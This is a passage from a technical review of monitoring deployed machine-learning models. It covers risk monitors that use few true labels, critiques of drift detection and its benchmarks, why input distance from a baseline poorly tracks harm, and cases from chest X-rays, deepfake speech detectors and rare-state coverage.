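Zhang and colleagues still use some true labels, but they need fewer because they also use labels from a second model. Suppose that a large language model labels 1,000 of the retailer's messages and disagrees with the sorter on 15% of them. Because the language model also makes mistakes, it and the staff both label another 100 messages. The sorter was wrong on 20 of these according to the staff's labels, and on 18 according to the language model's. The language model's labels therefore understate the error rate by 2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is $0.15+(0.20-0.18)=0.17$.

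In general, with $n$ true labels and $N$ synthetic ones, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-\eta\,\tilde\ell_i\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss according to a true label, $\tilde\ell$ the loss according to a synthetic one, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the synthetic labels get. On average, the two terms with $\eta$ cancel, so the estimate is correct on average however bad the language model is. The monitor then puts the estimates into the same kind of lower bound as before.

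The guarantee holds only if, at each step, the messages that staff label come from the same distribution as the others and the retailer sets $\eta$ using only earlier data. Unlike the two methods without labels, this one requires no assumption about the second model or the kind of drift, and a poor second model only delays the alarm.

The researchers gave the monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. In a test with photographs, they gradually added noise until the running risk crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the true labels, raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

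In another experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and from step 200 these included questions it could not answer. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Alarms came earlier with better labelling models. With an adaptive choice of $\eta$, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

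Using 15 synthetic labels per step saved only 30 to 40 true labels in the main comparisons. One reason is that the correction widens the range of possible estimates from between 0 and 1 to between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, which requires a larger safety margin. In the retailer's case, suppose the language model's labels reveal 84% of the sorter's errors and wrongly mark 4% of its correct answers as errors. With 15 synthetic labels for each true one, the variance of the estimate falls by 60%, but the alarm still takes about 250 true labels instead of 300, according to Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula. The experiments also allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a monitor whose alarm might take a model out of service.

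### Late labels and small groups

Engineers who monitor inputs can reply that an alarm based on errors comes only after the errors. If the retailer receives 200 messages a day and staff label 20 of them, collecting 300 labels takes 15 days. By then the sorter has sent about 600 messages to the wrong queue, about 420 more than it would have at the March error rate. The bank does not have complete labels for January's borrowers until the following January. If a change in the inputs caused the errors, an input monitor could have raised an alarm within days in either case.

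Podkopaev and Ramdas themselves give an example in which a change in the inputs is a useful warning. Points of one class lie near the centre of a circle and points of the other lie on its edge, but the reference includes only one side of the edge. A straight line separates the two classes well until points arrive from all around the circle. The model then fails, even though the correct answers have not changed. The researchers accept that a change in the inputs can be a sign that engineers should reconsider the type of model.

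An average error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 5% of the retailer's messages are about medicines and the sorter begins to get all of them wrong. If it gets 6% of the rest wrong, the overall error rate is $0.95\times0.06+0.05=10.7\%$. This is below the permitted 11%, so the change is not harmful by the monitor's definition, however much labelled data is collected.

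The retailer can give medicine messages a separate monitor. If the March sample contains 250 of them with 6% errors, and the error rate jumps to 60% at the start of monitoring, the same bounds trigger an alarm after about 34 labelled messages. At ten medicine messages a day, that takes three or four days if staff label them all. But someone has to think of the group in advance, and each additional group needs its own labels and its own share of the false alarm budget. A monitor that clusters embeddings might reveal a group nobody had thought of, but only if the group's messages have become more common or have changed.

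The retailer can combine the two approaches by having staff read the messages that an input monitor flags. It must not count those messages in the running risk as if they were a random sample, because the model may well make more errors on unusual messages than on the rest. Staff therefore need to keep labelling a random sample, even in weeks when the input monitor flags nothing.

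## The case that drift detection is an ill-posed task

Engineers who monitor inputs, behaviour or errors all assume that comparing two samples can show whether something has changed. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) question this assumption for data streams, in which items arrive one after another and the process that generates them may change at any time. They call drift detection "ill-posed". In mathematics, a problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, more than one, or one that changes sharply when the data change slightly. Gower-Winter and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean that a detector's answer depends on the choice of windows and that in practice nobody can check the answer.

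Critics who call drift detection ill-posed accept that real-world data drifts. They mainly criticize detectors whose alarms trigger model retraining, the usual arrangement in research on data streams.

### A mean that climbs steadily

Suppose the item arriving at time $i$ comes from a distribution $\mathcal D_i$. Testing whether $\mathcal D_0$ differs from $\mathcal D_{100}$ would ideally use many items from each, but the stream supplies only a few from any one moment. The detector therefore has to pool items from different times. It splits the items at some time $k$ and compares those before the split with those after it.

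In the researchers' example, item $i$ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean $i/10$, so the mean rises from 0 at time 0 to 10 at time 100. If the detector splits the data at the midpoint, the first window averages about 2.5 and the second about 7.5, a gap of 5, which is half the true change. Each window also mixes items with different means, which raises its standard deviation to about 1.76. The distributions at times 0 and 100 hardly overlap, but those of the two windows overlap by about 16%.

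Moving the cut does not make the gap any larger. The average is $k/20$ before the cut and $(k+100)/20$ after it, and

$$\frac{k+100}{20}-\frac{k}{20}=5$$

for every $k$. The position of the cut only determines which end the windows represent well. With $k=10$, the first window is close to $\mathcal D_0$, but the second covers means from 1 to 10.

An abrupt change has the same effect if the cut is in the wrong place. Suppose the share of technical questions among the retailer's messages jumps from 20% to 40% after message 700 of 1,000. A detector that cuts at message 500 finds 20% in the first half and 32% in the second, a rise of 12 percentage points instead of 20.

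These examples show that windows can distort the size of a change, but not that an alarm would be wrong. With 50 items in each window, a gap of 5 is about 14 standard errors, so almost any test would detect it. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that a detector might well flag the difference. Windows also cannot create drift if the items are independent and their distribution never changes, because any two windows fixed in advance then come from the same distribution, and a valid test raises alarms only at its false alarm rate.

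The argument is stronger when the data follow a regular cycle. If the retailer's customers ask about bills every morning and about parcels every evening, a detector with six-hour windows will find drift every day, while one with weekly windows will find none, and neither will be wrong. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), a survey by Read and Žliobaitė, uses "drift" only for unpredictable change, which would exclude this daily cycle. According to the survey, though, nobody can observe the true distribution behind real data, so the claim that a pattern is predictable remains a hypothesis. The retailer therefore has to decide what counts as normal before a test can measure departures from it.

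### Alarms that nobody can check

Grading a detector requires knowing when drift really occurred. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) sorts alarms into true, false and repeated ones by comparing their times with annotated drift points. Real streams rarely have such annotations. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, used 11 real-world streams and could grade alarms directly on only one of them, a set of insect recordings with five known changes. (A later section covers benchmarks that insert known drift into real data.)

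Researchers often evaluate a drift detector indirectly, by attaching it to a classifier, replacing the classifier with a new one at every alarm, and treating higher accuracy as evidence that the detector works. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this affirming the consequent. Even if correct alarms always led to higher accuracy, higher accuracy would not prove that the alarms were correct, because retraining can raise accuracy for other reasons.

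One such reason is that neighbouring items in a stream often have the same correct answer. Suppose that 90 of the retailer's last 100 messages are about late parcels. A sorter retrained on those 100 will send nearly everything to the delivery queue, and it will be right about 90% of the time while the run lasts. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), by Albert Bifet, showed that even a "detector" that does not look for change can raise a classifier's accuracy in this way. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' experiment, repeating the previous item's correct answer was right 84.8% of the time on a stream of electricity prices.

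Lukats and colleagues' benchmark shows how this distorts comparisons. They ran seven detectors that use only inputs, each with many settings, and reset a classifier at every alarm. The classifier's accuracy generally rose with the number of alarms up to a point and then fell, probably because it had too little data to learn from between resets.

On the insect recordings, they could compare accuracy with a direct measure, the mean time ratio:

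$$\mathrm{MTR}=\frac{\text{mean time between false alarms}}{\text{mean detection delay}}\times(1-\text{share of changes missed}).$$

The detector D3, which uses a version of the classifier test, had the best ratio, 104.6. IBDD, which measures the squared deviation between windows, had a ratio of only 7.0. But the best accuracy with IBDD was 66.6%, compared with 65.6% with D3, and IBDD had the highest accuracy on five of the 11 streams. Lukats and colleagues explain that IBDD can raise another alarm immediately after a reset, so it can trigger more retraining than the other detectors.

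The direct measure is also open to dispute. With the settings that gave D3 its winning ratio, D3 missed 60% of the changes, while IBDD missed 40%. D3 won mainly because its false alarms were about 20,700 items apart, compared with 2,450 for IBDD. A team that cares most about missed changes might prefer IBDD despite its lower score.

In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) generated artificial streams with known changes and replaced the drift detector with alarms raised at random. Higher classification accuracy was associated with fewer missed changes, but also with more false alarms and with alarms further from any real change. Accuracy therefore reflects one part of a detector's quality and can be higher when another part is worse.

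### Eleven streams and twenty-two methods

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested whether drift detectors are worth using. They used 11 real or semi-real data streams, including electricity prices, weather records, insect recordings and images of the Rialto Bridge. Two of the detectors, DDM and ADWIN, monitor the classifier's errors, and the other two, D3 and IBDD, monitor its inputs. Each alarm reset a simple classifier, either naive Bayes or a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive). For comparison, they reset the same classifiers at fixed intervals, usually every 60 items.

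The other methods included random forests, which are groups of decision trees that vote on the answer. The adaptive random forest has built-in drift detectors and replaces trees that do badly, while the Mondrian forest learns continuously without a detector. Two ordinary batch forests were retrained from scratch at fixed intervals, one on only recent items and the other on everything seen so far. Every method had to predict each answer before receiving it. The table gives percentage accuracy on four of the streams and each method's median rank among all 22 methods across all 11 streams.

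| Method | Electricity | Insects (abrupt) | Weather | Rialto | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree, never reset | 80.2 | 54.9 | 72.6 | 27.3 | 13 |
| Tree, reset at fixed intervals | 86.0 | 40.0 | 72.6 | 53.9 | 13 |
| Tree with DDM | 86.1 | 60.5 | 71.4 | 41.5 | 9 |
| Tree with ADWIN | 83.9 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 44.5 | 12 |
| Tree with D3 (tree version) | 86.4 | 59.4 | 72.2 | 55.8 | 9 |
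| Tree with IBDD | 86.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 | 36.1 | 11 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 72.8 | 2 |
| Mondrian forest | 85.0 | 67.2 | 76.4 | 82.8 | 3 |
| Batch forest, recent items | 81.9 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 4 |
| Batch forest, all items | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 3 |

The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of detector. The batch forests did well even though they learned only at intervals, while most other methods could learn from every item. When the researchers made the adaptive and Mondrian forests learn only at intervals too, one of the two batch forests came first on all 11 streams. The batch forest that kept all its data beat the adaptive forest on eight. Gower-Winter and colleagues ask what purpose a detector serves if keeping old data and retraining on it works so well.

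The comparison between detectors and fixed schedules is less damaging. With Hoeffding trees, all four detectors had a better median rank than fixed resets. With naive Bayes, fixed resets ranked 12th, ahead of DDM and ADWIN but behind IBDD and the better of two versions of D3. The researchers used default settings throughout, and a reset every 60 items was too frequent for the insect recordings, where the Hoeffding tree did better with no resets.

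The success of the batch forests also does not show that detection is useless. A forest normally beats a single tree, and the best method in the main comparison was a forest with detectors. Isolating the detector's contribution requires changing the detector while keeping the model fixed.

### Replacing the detector with chance

Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, ran such a control. They took Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble of 30 Hoeffding trees that replaces its worst member whenever ADWIN raises an alarm, and substituted a trigger that fires at random. If the two versions do equally well, the benefit comes from the ensemble or from the replacements and not from detecting drift. These are their accuracies on six real streams:

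| Stream | With ADWIN | With the random trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 89.80% | 89.96% |
| Nebraska weather | 78.11% | 78.47% |
| Airline delays | 63.14% | 64.62% |
| Parking spaces | 90.36% | 90.08% |
| Forest cover | 91.70% | 87.88% |
| Poker hands | 87.60% | 79.61% |

ADWIN made no useful difference on the first four streams. The researchers set the random trigger to the rate that worked best for a single tree, and for weather, airlines and parking that rate was zero. On those three streams, the ensemble apparently did about as well with no alarms as with ADWIN.

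On the last two streams, ADWIN clearly beat the random trigger. However, the trigger fired on 3% of items for forest cover and 4% for poker hands. Those rates were chosen for a single tree and may not suit an ensemble of 30, so part of ADWIN's lead could come from a badly chosen control. For forest cover, repeating the previous item's correct label beat both versions, with 95.06% accuracy.

### Why a correct alarm may be a poor reason to retrain

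An engineer who wants an accurate model needs to know whether retraining is worth its cost, and detecting a change in the data does not answer that question. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) criticises research on drift detectors for treating every detection as a signal to retrain.

Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested this with artificial streams of 1,000 items, each containing one abrupt change at a known time. Their classifiers learned from every item and restarted from scratch at each alarm. On streams where the change reversed the correct answers, detecting it clearly helped. On streams with a mild change, classifiers that received a correct alarm made more errors than those that received none, because the reset discarded knowledge that was still useful. Lower accuracy after an alarm therefore does not prove that the alarm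 was false. More false alarms were associated with more errors in 26 of 36 combinations of stream, classifier and detector, and with fewer errors in only two.

The timing of alarms matters even more when the number of retrainings is limited. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) allowed a model 5, 10 or 20 retrainings over 10,000 items and kept it unchanged in between. After an abrupt change halfway through, retraining on a fixed schedule gave 70.3% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for retraining when errors passed a threshold and 61.4% for retraining on ADWIN's alarms. After a gradual change, the figures were 71.2%, 61.4% and 55.2%. The error threshold triggered most of its retrainings on noise before the change, while ADWIN often triggered fewer than the limit allowed.

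When two patterns alternated, both reactive methods did slightly better than the schedule, but the better method's advantage was not statistically significant. The experiments used a simple linear model that received every correct answer immediately. When the model also learned from each item as it arrived, none of the retraining policies made a practical difference.

### Alerting a person, with a fixed reference

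Much of this criticism does not apply to a monitor whose alarms prompt a person to investigate. A false alarm does not harm the retailer's sorter, although investigating it takes time. Staff can also confirm some alarms afterwards, as the provider Parasail did for Leshin and colleagues. *Learning from Data Streams* argues that accurate prediction does not require explicit drift detection, but accepts that modelling drift can help people interpret data or be a goal in itself.

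A fixed, documented reference also makes the question clearer. The retailer can ask whether this week's messages differ from the 5,000 on which staff checked the sorter in March, rather than whether an unseen process has changed at some unknown time. It has both samples, and the comparison has practical meaning because staff measured the sorter's accuracy on the March messages.

In the example with the climbing mean, a detector that keeps the first ten items as its reference and compares them with the last ten finds a gap of about 9, close to the true 10. It avoids the problem by leaving out the items in between. A later section gives a theorem on which changes each choice of windows can reveal.

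A change can still look smaller than it is when averaged over the current window. If delivery complaints double from 30% to 60% of messages for the last two days of a week, the weekly share is about 39%, assuming equal traffic each day. The retailer also can't tell from a fixed reference whether a difference matters. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that detection still has a purpose, but they want researchers to find out where and how data change instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

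The two uses need different evidence. For retraining, a fair test would keep the model, the number of retrainings and the amount of training data the same, and change only the dates. If a detector triggers 12 retrainings in a year, an engineer could replay that year with 1,000 random sets of 12 dates. The detector's timing is useful if retraining on its dates makes the model more accurate than retraining on, say, 95% of the random sets does. Almeida and colleagues' control is close to this test, but it does not match the number of alarms.

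A monitor used for alerting should be tested without retraining. Staff could review 20 weeks with alarms and 20 without, in mixed order and without knowing which had alarms, and look for a documented cause such as a new product or a courier strike. If they found a cause for 14 of the weeks with alarms and 3 of those without, that would be good evidence that the monitor detects real events. The same monitor could still fail the retraining test, as Vaquet and Hinder's mild changes show.

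## Whether distance from the baseline tracks harm

When staff trace an alarm to a new product or a courier strike, the change is real, but its size doesn't reliably show whether the sorter now makes more mistakes.

Suppose the retailer's messages fall into two regions of the embedding space, A and B, with half the traffic in each. The sorter misclassifies 5% of messages in A and 20% in B, so its overall error rate is 12.5%. The table shows three things that could happen next, with the population stability index for the two regions.

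| Change | Share of traffic in A | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Traffic moves to A | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 0.88 |
| Traffic moves to B | 10% | 5% | 20% | 18.5% | 0.88 |
| Correct answers in A change | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0 |

When traffic moves to A, the index rises to 0.88, far above the rule-of-thumb limit of 0.25, but the error rate falls by about half. When the same share moves to B, the index rises to the same value and the error rate rises too. The most harmful change leaves the index at zero because customers write exactly what they wrote before, so no input monitor can detect it.

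### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the error rate

More data would not help. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, consider an engineer who knows the reference distribution of messages and correct queues perfectly, and the distribution of live messages perfectly too. The live error rate of a model $f$ is

$$R_{\text{live}}(f)=\sum_x P_{\text{live}}(x)\,\bigl[1-P_{\text{live}}(Y=f(x)\mid x)\bigr].$$

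The engineer knows the first factor but not the second. Garg and colleagues prove that the engineer can work out an arbitrary classifier's error if and only if the available knowledge and assumptions leave just one possible $P_{\text{live}}(Y\mid X)$.

For a finite set of messages the proof is short. If only one set of conditional probabilities is possible, the formula gives the error. Now suppose that two are possible and that they disagree about some message $x$ that customers do send. One of them gives "billing" a higher probability than the other does, so it must give some other queue, say "delivery", a lower one. Take two classifiers that are identical except that the first sends $x$ to billing and the second sends it to delivery. Their accuracies differ by

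$$P_{\text{live}}(x)\,\bigl[P_{\text{live}}(\text{billing}\mid x)-P_{\text{live}}(\text{delivery}\mid x)\bigr],$$

which has a different value under each possibility. At least one of the two classifiers therefore has two possible error rates, and unlabelled messages cannot show which is right.

Earlier proofs showed that the same information is not enough to find the best model for the new data. This result shows that measuring an arbitrary model's performance on that data is just as hard. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) cites further theorems on the limits of recognising unfamiliar data at all. These results don't rule out a method that works for one model and one kind of change, and every practical method depends on some assumption about the model or the change.

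### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

Two assumptions are common. One is pure covariate shift, which is input drift without any concept drift. The other is pure label shift, as when a courier strike brings more delivery complaints of the usual kind. Under either one, the engineer can estimate the live error by reweighting the labelled reference data:

$$R_{\text{live}}=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\bigl[w\,\ell(f(X),Y)\bigr],\qquad w=\frac{P_{\text{live}}(X)}{P_{\text{ref}}(X)}\ \text{ or }\ w=\frac{P_{\text{live}}(Y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(Y)}.$$

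In the two-region example, covariate shift holds when traffic moves to A. Region A contributed 2.5 percentage points to the old error rate and region B contributed 10. The weights are the ratios of new to old traffic share, $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for A and $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for B, so the new error rate is $1.8\times2.5+0.2\times10=6.5\%$.

It is hard to know which assumption holds. A crude sorter, for example, might send a message to the delivery queue if it contains the word "parcel" and to the billing queue otherwise. In March, half the messages belonged in each queue. The word appeared in 90% of the delivery messages and 30% of the billing ones, so it appeared in 60% of all messages, and the sorter was wrong 20% of the time. This month the word appears in 78% of messages.

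Under label shift, the share of delivery messages must have risen to 80%, because $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$. The sorter still gets 10% of delivery messages and 30% of billing messages wrong, so its error rate has fallen to 14%. Under covariate shift, a quarter of the messages with the word still belong in billing and an eighth of those without it still belong in delivery, so the error rate has risen to $0.78\times25\%+0.22\times12.5\%\approx22\%$. The same unlabelled messages are consistent with both error rates. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves.

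The covariate shift assumption fails when the retailer moves refunds to another team. Reweighting also requires every kind of live message to appear in the reference, so it cannot help with a new product that has no labelled examples. Embeddings can break the assumption too. If "my parcel has arrived" and "my parcel has not arrived" receive nearly the same vector, a change in their proportions changes the correct answer for that vector, even though the correct answer for each sentence stays the same. The label shift assumption fails when the wording within a class changes, as when customers start sending chat fragments.

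A third assumption is that the relationship between the model's confidence and its mistakes stays the same. Garg and colleagues rely on this assumption in a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. If the sorter was wrong on 6% of the March messages, the engineer finds the confidence level that 6% of those messages fell below. If 11% of this week's messages fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 11%.

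On natural variations of the ImageNet photographs, this estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On four data sets where familiar classes contained subtypes missing from the training data, its average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 when the subtypes were familiar. The method is therefore least accurate when the content is new, which is what semantic monitors are meant to detect. It also can't detect concept drift, because the same message always receives the same confidence.

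### Changes that the model ignores

Distance can also grow without any effect on the model's output. A classifier usually computes its final scores from an internal embedding $h$ as $Wh+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta=0$, then

$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b.$$

For instance, suppose an embedding has two dimensions and the score is $2h_1-h_2$. An item that moves from $(3,1)$ to $(4,3)$ travels a distance of about 2.2, but its score stays at 5.

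In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) took two public classifiers of chest X-rays and shifted their 1,024-number internal embeddings of 2,000 images in a direction that the final layer ignores. A monitor that applied MMD to the embeddings, compressed to 64 dimensions, raised an alarm in all six tests. A monitor of the five output scores raised none. The outputs had changed by less than one part in a trillion, so the embedding monitor had detected a real but harmless change.

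The researchers then distorted the images themselves in ten ways, such as blurring or brightening, at three strengths each. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On undistorted images, both raised false alarms at close to the expected rate.

To test whether a larger distance meant more harm, they measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. They fitted a line relating distance to the rise in the Brier score, using one model and nine kinds of distortion, then used the line to predict the rise for the other model and the tenth kind. The table gives the average error of these predictions.

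| Signal | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| None (predict the average rise) | 0.0148 |
| Shift in the average embedding | 0.0153 |
| MMD between embeddings | 0.0164 |
| Shift in the average output probability | 0.0068 |

Distance between embeddings predicted harm no better than a method that ignored the images, while the shift in output probabilities halved the error. The order reversed when the researchers measured harm by the drop in AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. MMD between embeddings then had 43% less error than the simple average, and the shift in probabilities had 63% more. In an exploratory test with two other networks, embedding distance did help to predict the Brier score, although output probabilities again did better.

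The distortions were artificial, and both of the original classifiers missed the researchers' minimum standard for accuracy. These weaknesses affect the ranking of signals but not the six tests with ignored directions, where the result follows from the algebra. Distance in a general text-embedding model is an even weaker guide to harm, because the model did not learn its dimensions from the sorter's task.

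Mougan and colleagues describe the same problem for tables of numbers, where a column that the model ignores can drift. They propose monitoring how much each column contributes to the predictions. This prevents some alarms about harmless drift, but not all. In one of their examples, the correct answer is the sum of two columns plus noise, and the columns swap ranges. The contributions change, but the model adds the columns as accurately as before.

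Contributions can also stay stable while errors shift from one kind to another. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added strong noise to the age and race columns of COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether American defendants will reoffend. For the group they treated as protected, accuracy fell only from 64% to 60%, but the share of non-reoffenders the model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70%. The ranking of the most important columns hardly changed. A retailer or a court that tolerates a five-point rise in overall error would not count this change as harm.

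The combined monitor that Zafar and colleagues propose raised an alarm on the COMPAS data. But it raised an alarm in every test they ran, including a test on household spending in which noise moved a model's AUC from 87.00% to 86.99%. Its alarms therefore don't help distinguish the two cases.

### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

Natural changes provide a more realistic test than added noise. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They monitored a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Their most sensitive monitor applied MMD to an embedding of each image combined with the classifier's 14 outputs. To look for drift during the pandemic, they compared samples of 500 images from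 two periods of about a month each, with a month between them.

In March 2020, images with cloudy patches in both lungs became much more common, and fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. The monitor detected this drift after some delay, and later detected the end of the first wave. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, stayed fairly stable throughout.

Kore and colleagues conclude that a team cannot rely on accuracy to reveal drift. Their result is equally good evidence that drift does not reliably indicate a loss of accuracy. Which conclusion matters more depends on whether the stable AUC means the model was safe, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

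A program extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, so a change in how the radiologists wrote during the pandemic could have affected the labels. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC did not measure whether the classifier could recognise the new disease. Averaging can also hide changes in individual findings. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it would not change if the model overstated every patient's risk by half.

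The artificial tests also showed that distance depends on who the new patients are. With 4,000 images in each sample, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, while patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. With samples of 500, even a 50% increase in male patients triggered no alarm. The researchers could not explain the difference between age groups. A hospital that treated the p-value as a measure of risk would therefore be more concerned about an increase in young patients than in old ones, without a medical reason.

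A drift alarm can still keep an accuracy measurement from going out of date. Suppose the retailer's staff always label nine messages from region A for every one from region B, because traffic once had that mix, and they measure an error rate of 6.5%. If 90% of traffic is now in region B, the true rate is 18.5%, but the staff will keep measuring 6.5% until someone tells them to change the sample. Kore and colleagues make a similar argument for hospitals.

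Kore also worked on a follow-up, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which looks specifically for shifts that reduce accuracy. According to the 2026 review *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a monitor that needs no labels detected harmful shifts in data on 143,049 patients at seven hospitals, and updating the model after drift alarms gave better results during COVID-19 than leaving it unchanged. The review reports an AUC gain of 0.44, which would be implausibly large on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, so the figure may be in percentage points. The comparison also doesn't show that updating after alarms works better than updating on a fixed schedule.

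Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Their models, thresholds and purposes stayed the same, but their performance fell below the level measured before launch. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, often worsened before the models' ability to rank patients by risk did.

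This suggests that a hospital may learn more from counting blank laboratory fields than from measuring how far its patients have moved from the baseline. The study covers only four anonymous systems at one organisation, and it cannot establish that the missing data caused the decline. The finding is consistent with the Canadian result, where calibration could have worsened while AUC stayed stable.

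### Alarms about genuine recordings

Detectors of fake speech offer another test, because new voice-cloning tools keep appearing and labels are scarce. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, store two baselines, one made from the genuine recordings in the detector's training data and one from the fakes. For a recording with embedding $z$, the monitor computes its Mahalanobis distance from each:

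$$d_c(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)},\qquad c\in\{\text{genuine},\text{fake}\}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average reference embedding and $\hat\Sigma_c$ describes how widely the reference embeddings spread in each direction. A deviation of a given size therefore adds more to the distance in a direction where they vary little. In some directions they vary so little that tiny deviations would produce huge distances, so the researchers blend the measured spread, weighted 10%, with an equal spread in all directions, weighted 90%.

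For each baseline, the researchers set a distance limit that 95% of the baseline's own recordings fall within. A new recording within that limit counts as close to the baseline. If it is close to exactly one baseline, the system accepts the detector's answer. If it is close to both or to neither, the monitor sends it to a person for review.

The researchers tested four detectors on two standard benchmarks, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5, and on a collection called In-the-Wild. The table shows some results for the two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5. For comparison, the last column gives the share of fakes that would get through if the system chose the same proportion of recordings for review at random.

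| Detector and test recordings | Sent to review | Fakes accepted, no monitor | Fakes accepted, with monitor | Fakes accepted, random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 99.7% | 59.43% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 78.0% | 32.28% | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 81.1% | 17.29% | 0.00% | 3.3% |
| MHFA, In-the-Wild | 79.5% | 61.72% | 0.02% | 12.7% |

In the first row, the drop from 59% to 0.15% comes almost entirely from sending nearly everything to review. In the other three rows, the monitor did far better than random review, so distance from the two baselines carried information about which fakes the detector would miss.

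But about four-fifths of recordings went to review even on ASVspoof 5, the benchmark on which these detectors were trained. Genuine recordings account for part of this share, probably because the test set contains many kinds of audio compression that the training set lacks. MHFA misclassified at most about 17% of the recordings in the third row, so more than three-quarters of the alerts there were for recordings it had classified correctly. Prokeš and colleagues note that a team can loosen the 95% rule, but they did not measure how many fakes would then get through.

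Inputs close to the baseline could also be misclassified. When a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 was applied to ASVspoof 5, some genuine recordings fell close to the fake baseline, so the monitor classed them as familiar and the system rejected them as fakes without review. For one detector, these errors made up 3.7% of all recordings.

### Errors without any shift

A model can also fail on rare cases that were rare in the reference too. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure of how much live traffic falls into such cases. Divide the possible inputs into states, such as detailed message topics, and let $N_n(x)$ be the number of times that state $x$ occurs among $n$ reference items. The blind-spot mass at threshold $\tau$ is the probability that a live item belongs to a state with fewer than $\tau$ examples:

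$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb 1\bigl[N_n(x)<\tau\bigr].$$

For $\tau=1$, this is the probability of a state that never occurred in the reference. It seems impossible to estimate from the reference alone, but the Good–Turing estimator does so with a simple count:

$$\hat B_n(1)=\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of states that occurred exactly once. To see why, remove one reference message at random and ask whether its topic still occurs among the rest. It does not if the message was the only one on its topic, and the chance of picking such a message is $f_1/n$. If 150 topics occurred once among the retailer's 5,000 March messages, about 3% of future messages should be on topics that March did not contain, even if customers' habits stay exactly the same.

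Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on well-covered and poorly covered states:

$$\text{Acc}=(1-B_n(\tau))\,\text{Acc}_{\text{covered}}+B_n(\tau)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{rare}}.$$

Suppose that 10% of messages are on topics with fewer than five examples, and that the sorter gets 70% of these messages right and 95% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%, and the rare topics account for 40% of its mistakes. The live messages come from the same distribution as the reference, so any alarm from a drift monitor will be false. A risk monitor will not respond to these mistakes, because the error rate was just as high in March.

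Pal and colleagues applied the measure to 1,674 short recordings from wrist sensors that track people's activities, and to 275 hospital admissions grouped by the first four characters of the diagnosis code. In both datasets, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They take this agreement as a sign that deployed models generally have poor coverage.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the blind-spot mass depends on how finely researchers divide the states. With only 275 admissions and hundreds of possible codes, nearly every code will be rare. In another data set, on physical activities, Pal and colleagues divided 14 states into 44 and then 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time.

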